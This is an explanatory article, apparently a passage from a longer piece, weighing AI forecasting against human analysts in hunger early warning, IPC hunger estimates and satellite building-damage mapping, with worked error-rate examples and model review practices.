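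The estimated effects are uncertain too. Under the IPC classification, an unmeasured factor could explain them away if it raised both the chance of a shock and the chance of a crisis by 20–40%, as a government's collapse plausibly could.

### The case for keeping analysts responsible

Aid cuts have made automation tempting because a model costs less to run than a network of analysts. Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues argue in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (*Nature Food*, 2026) that warning systems should use AI selectively and under expert oversight. They favor more AI for satellite images and for crop and climate forecasts, where data are plentiful, but are wary of using it to predict hunger directly.

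Their main example is from East Africa in 2022. According to the University of Maryland, some households had reached the most severe level of hunger, but representative survey data did not show it. Analysts realised that the Household Hunger Scale, a short set of questions about going without food, was understating the crisis, so they added reports of household debt, livestock sales and the condition of the animals. Weston Anderson, who works at the university, says the warning would have come much later without human expertise.

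A model could have used data on debt and livestock if someone had collected them regularly. It was harder to realise that a standard measure had stopped working. A model trained to predict that measure would have reproduced its error and still appeared accurate when tested against withheld survey data.

Button (2026), in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, presents FEWS NET's position with a similar example. The network tried to track herds in East Africa with satellite images taken around noon each day. The images showed no cattle because cattle stand under trees for shade at that hour. People labelling those images to train and test a detector would have missed the hidden cattle too, so the detector could still have passed its test. Someone who knew how cattle behave could spot the mistake without statistics.

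In the same article, Dave English, a data engineer at FEWS NET, asks how a global model would handle a new shock like the war in Ukraine, when major exporters of wheat and fertiliser stopped selling and prices soared. If food prices never rose by more than 50% in the training data of a model built from decision trees, no tree has a question that separates a rise of 60% from one of 200%, so the model gives both the same forecast. An analyst can work out that a family's money will buy a third as much grain after prices triple, even if prices have never tripled before.

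WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* warns that parties to a conflict sometimes alter data deliberately. Analysts may know which local office has a reason to exaggerate or hide a shortage, but a model would need examples of such manipulation to detect it, and those are scarce.

Models can fail in these ways, but the arguments do not show how often analysts prevent the failures. FEWS NET chose the examples in its article and has an interest in the conclusion. English and Tim Hoffine, another FEWS NET manager, also co-wrote the *Nature Food* commentary. However, people who build the models, such as Mélissande Machefer and Michele Meroni, co-wrote it too, so it is not just a defence of analysts' jobs.

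### Analysts also make mistakes

FEWS NET's analysts have trouble with new shocks too. In the summer of 2020, they overestimated how much COVID-19 would worsen hunger and predicted emergencies in Yemen and Sudan that did not happen. In the second half of 2019, forecasts for Somalia were unusually poor because heavy rain and flash floods followed a long drought. Sudden violence explains much of the low accuracy in South Sudan. The independent evaluation also found that accuracy was about 3% lower in the years after 2019 than in 2017–2019, despite better data.

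Committees of specialists from governments, UN agencies and charities meet two to four times a year to agree on IPC phases. These committees seem to make a more systematic error. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) examined nearly 10,000 of their area assessments in 33 countries. An area is classed as in crisis once 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. The researchers found more assessments just below that threshold than a smooth distribution would produce, and fewer just above it.

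The researchers also had some of the household data that the committees had used. They averaged the hunger measures for each area and calculated that 293.1 million people would be in phase 3 or worse, compared with the committees' 226.9 million, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. The committees had therefore missed about one person in five. The undercount was worse when the measures disagreed, and the researchers suspect that committees chose lower figures to avoid accusations of exaggeration.

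Nobody can observe the true number, and an average of several imperfect measures may also be wrong. If all the measures understate hunger, as the Household Hunger Scale did in East Africa, the real undercount is larger. Analysts' judgement raised the estimate above the survey data in East Africa, but in most of these assessments it seems to have lowered the estimate.

The same researchers interviewed more than 20 humanitarian decision-makers and analysts. A common worry was that the IPC inflates its numbers. One donor thought committees had an incentive to do so because reporting more people in crisis would attract more money. Interviewees also called the committees' closed meetings a "black box", a complaint usually made about deep networks. The group was small and chosen by the researchers, so it does not represent aid workers in general. But these people used the system, and the data suggest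 that it tends to undercount people in crisis, contrary to their worry. Users' trust in a forecast is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

A model trained on the committees' phases would also undercount. Someone would first have to correct the phases, which requires deciding how to combine the conflicting measures.

Supporters of news-based forecasts argue that traditional measures are also slow, because committees meet a few times a year while newspapers appear daily. In Jamaame, a district in southern Somalia, the share of articles mentioning violence began to rise five months before the district went from food-insecurity phase 2 to phase 4 in July 2011. The official count showed no conflict deaths there until the summer of 2012. In Yambio, in South Sudan, news about crop pests peaked five months before the phase rose in early 2017.

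Balashankar and colleagues picked these cases after the crises had happened, and compared the news with other data rather than with analysts' forecasts from the time. FEWS NET also updates its forecasts in the months between full reports. The table of outbreaks is better evidence, because it counts false alarms as well as successes. The news model does worse in places that journalists rarely cover, and government censorship could keep a crisis out of its data. However, when the researchers removed the ten largest news sources, which supplied 38% of the articles, the combined model's error rose by 39% but stayed below that of the model without news.

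Publicity for the method overstates the evidence. An article on PreventionWeb reports 46% higher accuracy than "existing systems" across 37 countries. The 2023 study contains a matching figure, but it measures the increase in outbreaks found, from 1,145 to 1,677, when the researchers added news to their own model in 21 countries. It does not compare the model with FEWS NET or any other system in use.

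### HungerMap Live in Somalia

WFP says its forecasts have already helped people. *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families*, a UN News story from August 2026 reprinted by allAfrica, describes how staff used HungerMap Live to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu. WFP then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who leads WFP's analysis team in Somalia, said of the coming malnutrition, "we knew it prior".

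The story suggests that the tool influenced a real decision, which accuracy tests cannot show. The aid may not have arrived early, though, because the story also describes dangerously malnourished children filling the district's clinics. WFP might also have found Burhakaba without the tool. WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had put Somalia on their list of the most worrying hotspots in June, and local staff might have chosen the same district.

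To estimate what the map added, someone would need to record which districts staff would have chosen without it, then measure hunger in the districts where the map changed their choice. Even a perfect ranking would have a limited effect in Somalia, where WFP can reach only one in ten of the people who need help. Renk himself said that better priorities do not make the shortage acceptable.

Forecasts also depend on data that are becoming scarcer. WFP says its data collection shrank by a quarter in a year. The World Bank notes that a recent global report on food crises had no usable hunger data for 18 of the 65 countries it selected. In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) reports that in several emergencies, the areas with the weakest data were also among the most vulnerable, and the models sometimes rated their risk too low because few reports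 came out of them. He recommends that analysts mark such areas for a closer look instead of treating them as safe.

### Maps of damaged buildings

After an earthquake, storm or bombardment, response teams need a quick assessment of the damage. A team trains a model on satellite images from before and after the event, in which people have labelled buildings as damaged or undamaged. The model then classifies every building in the area much faster than people could. Utkar writes that this gives response leaders a first picture during the hours or days when they cannot reach the area, so they can send inspectors where damage seems worst.

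Shadows, debris and changes in vegetation can all look like damage. The "after" image may have longer shadows because the satellite passed at a different hour. Old "before" images also cause errors, since a house that its owner demolished last year looks as if last week's storm destroyed it. Real damage can also be hard to see from above. A building can lose its ground floor in an earthquake and still have an intact roof, and floodwater can ruin a house without changing its outline.

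Models also do worse in new places, because the labelled examples often come from only a few regions. A model trained on images of collapsed concrete flats may miss a collapsed mud-brick house, which can resemble bare ground.

The same error rates have very different effects in different towns. In the invented example below, each town has 10,000 buildings, and the model detects 80% of destroyed buildings and wrongly marks 5% of the others as destroyed.

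| | Badly hit town | Lightly hit town |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings destroyed | 4,000 | 200 |
| Correctly marked | 3,200 | 160 |
| Wrongly marked | 300 | 490 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 91% | 25% |

An inspector in the lightly hit town would find three out of four marked buildings still standing. The map also understates the difference between the towns, as poverty maps do with rich and poor villages. It marks about five times as many buildings in the badly hit town as in the lightly hit one, but the true ratio is 20 to 1.

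If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the totals. It subtracts the 500 marks it would expect with no damage and divides by 0.75, the difference between the two rates. For the lightly hit town, this gives (650 − 500)/0.75 = 200, the true number. But if local roofs raise the false-alarm rate to 8%, the map marks 944 buildings and the same correction gives 592, almost three times the true number. The team therefore needs error rates from the town itself.

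Utkar says that local experts have to review the maps before anyone acts on them. If they inspect only marked buildings, they will find the false alarms but not the destroyed buildings the model missed. In the badly hit town, 800 of the 6,500 unmarked buildings are destroyed, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 12 destroyed buildings. In the lightly hit town, a sample of the same size would probably contain none. A team with little time could check 100 marked and 100 unmarked buildings in each town, which would be enough to judge whether the map is usable there.

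Utkar also describes a flood model in Bangladesh and a wildfire model in Australia. The flood model compared current rainfall with conditions before past floods and sometimes brought planning discussions forward by several days, but gaps in rainfall records and unusual weather made it less reliable. The wildfire model searched satellite and drone images for signs of fire. It raised false alarms, and cloud and smoke made it less accurate. Responders came to trust it over several fire seasons as they compared its alarms with what they found on the ground. Such comparisons are a sounder basis for trust than a convincing heat map, but teams that face a rare disaster may never get enough cases to make them.

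Utkar's article gives no error rates and does not compare the results with seasons or teams that did not use the tools, so the several days gained in Bangladesh may partly reflect better preparation in general. He writes for Omdena, a company that works on such projects. His admissions of failure are more credible than his reports of success, since his employer gains nothing from them.

### What organisations check before they use a model

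Utkar suggests that a team ask what data a model uses, how recent and complete those data are, which groups of people they may leave out, how the outputs are verified, and who will maintain the system. The last question is easy to neglect, but a model that nobody retrains goes out of date, as the phone model in Togo did within 18 months.

Anderson and colleagues go further and want independent auditors to accredit models before anyone uses them to inform decisions, according to WorldPop, whose director is one of the group. They also want developers to label each version so that people can later find out which model produced a forecast. FEWS NET holds its own analysts to a related standard. Button writes that the network must be able to explain how it produced an analysis, why it made certain assumptions and what remains uncertain.

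OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, uses peer review for predictive models. An outside reviewer can catch faults that an accuracy figure doesn't show. For example, Machefer and colleagues filled gaps in their price data before splitting the data by date, so some inputs may contain information from after the forecast was made. They disclose this and expect the effect to be small. A reviewer could ask them to repeat the test without the filled values. However, reviewers cannot predict how well a model will perform in the next war, so teams still have to check forecasts against later measurements.

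None of these requirements includes a role for residents of the affected areas. Jan Eijkenaar, a reader commenting on Utkar's article, asked whether residents should help design and govern such tools, since deciding who is in need is also an exercise of power. Residents could also correct the predictions. They often know which houses are unsafe despite an intact roof, and herders could have told FEWS NET where their cattle were at noon.
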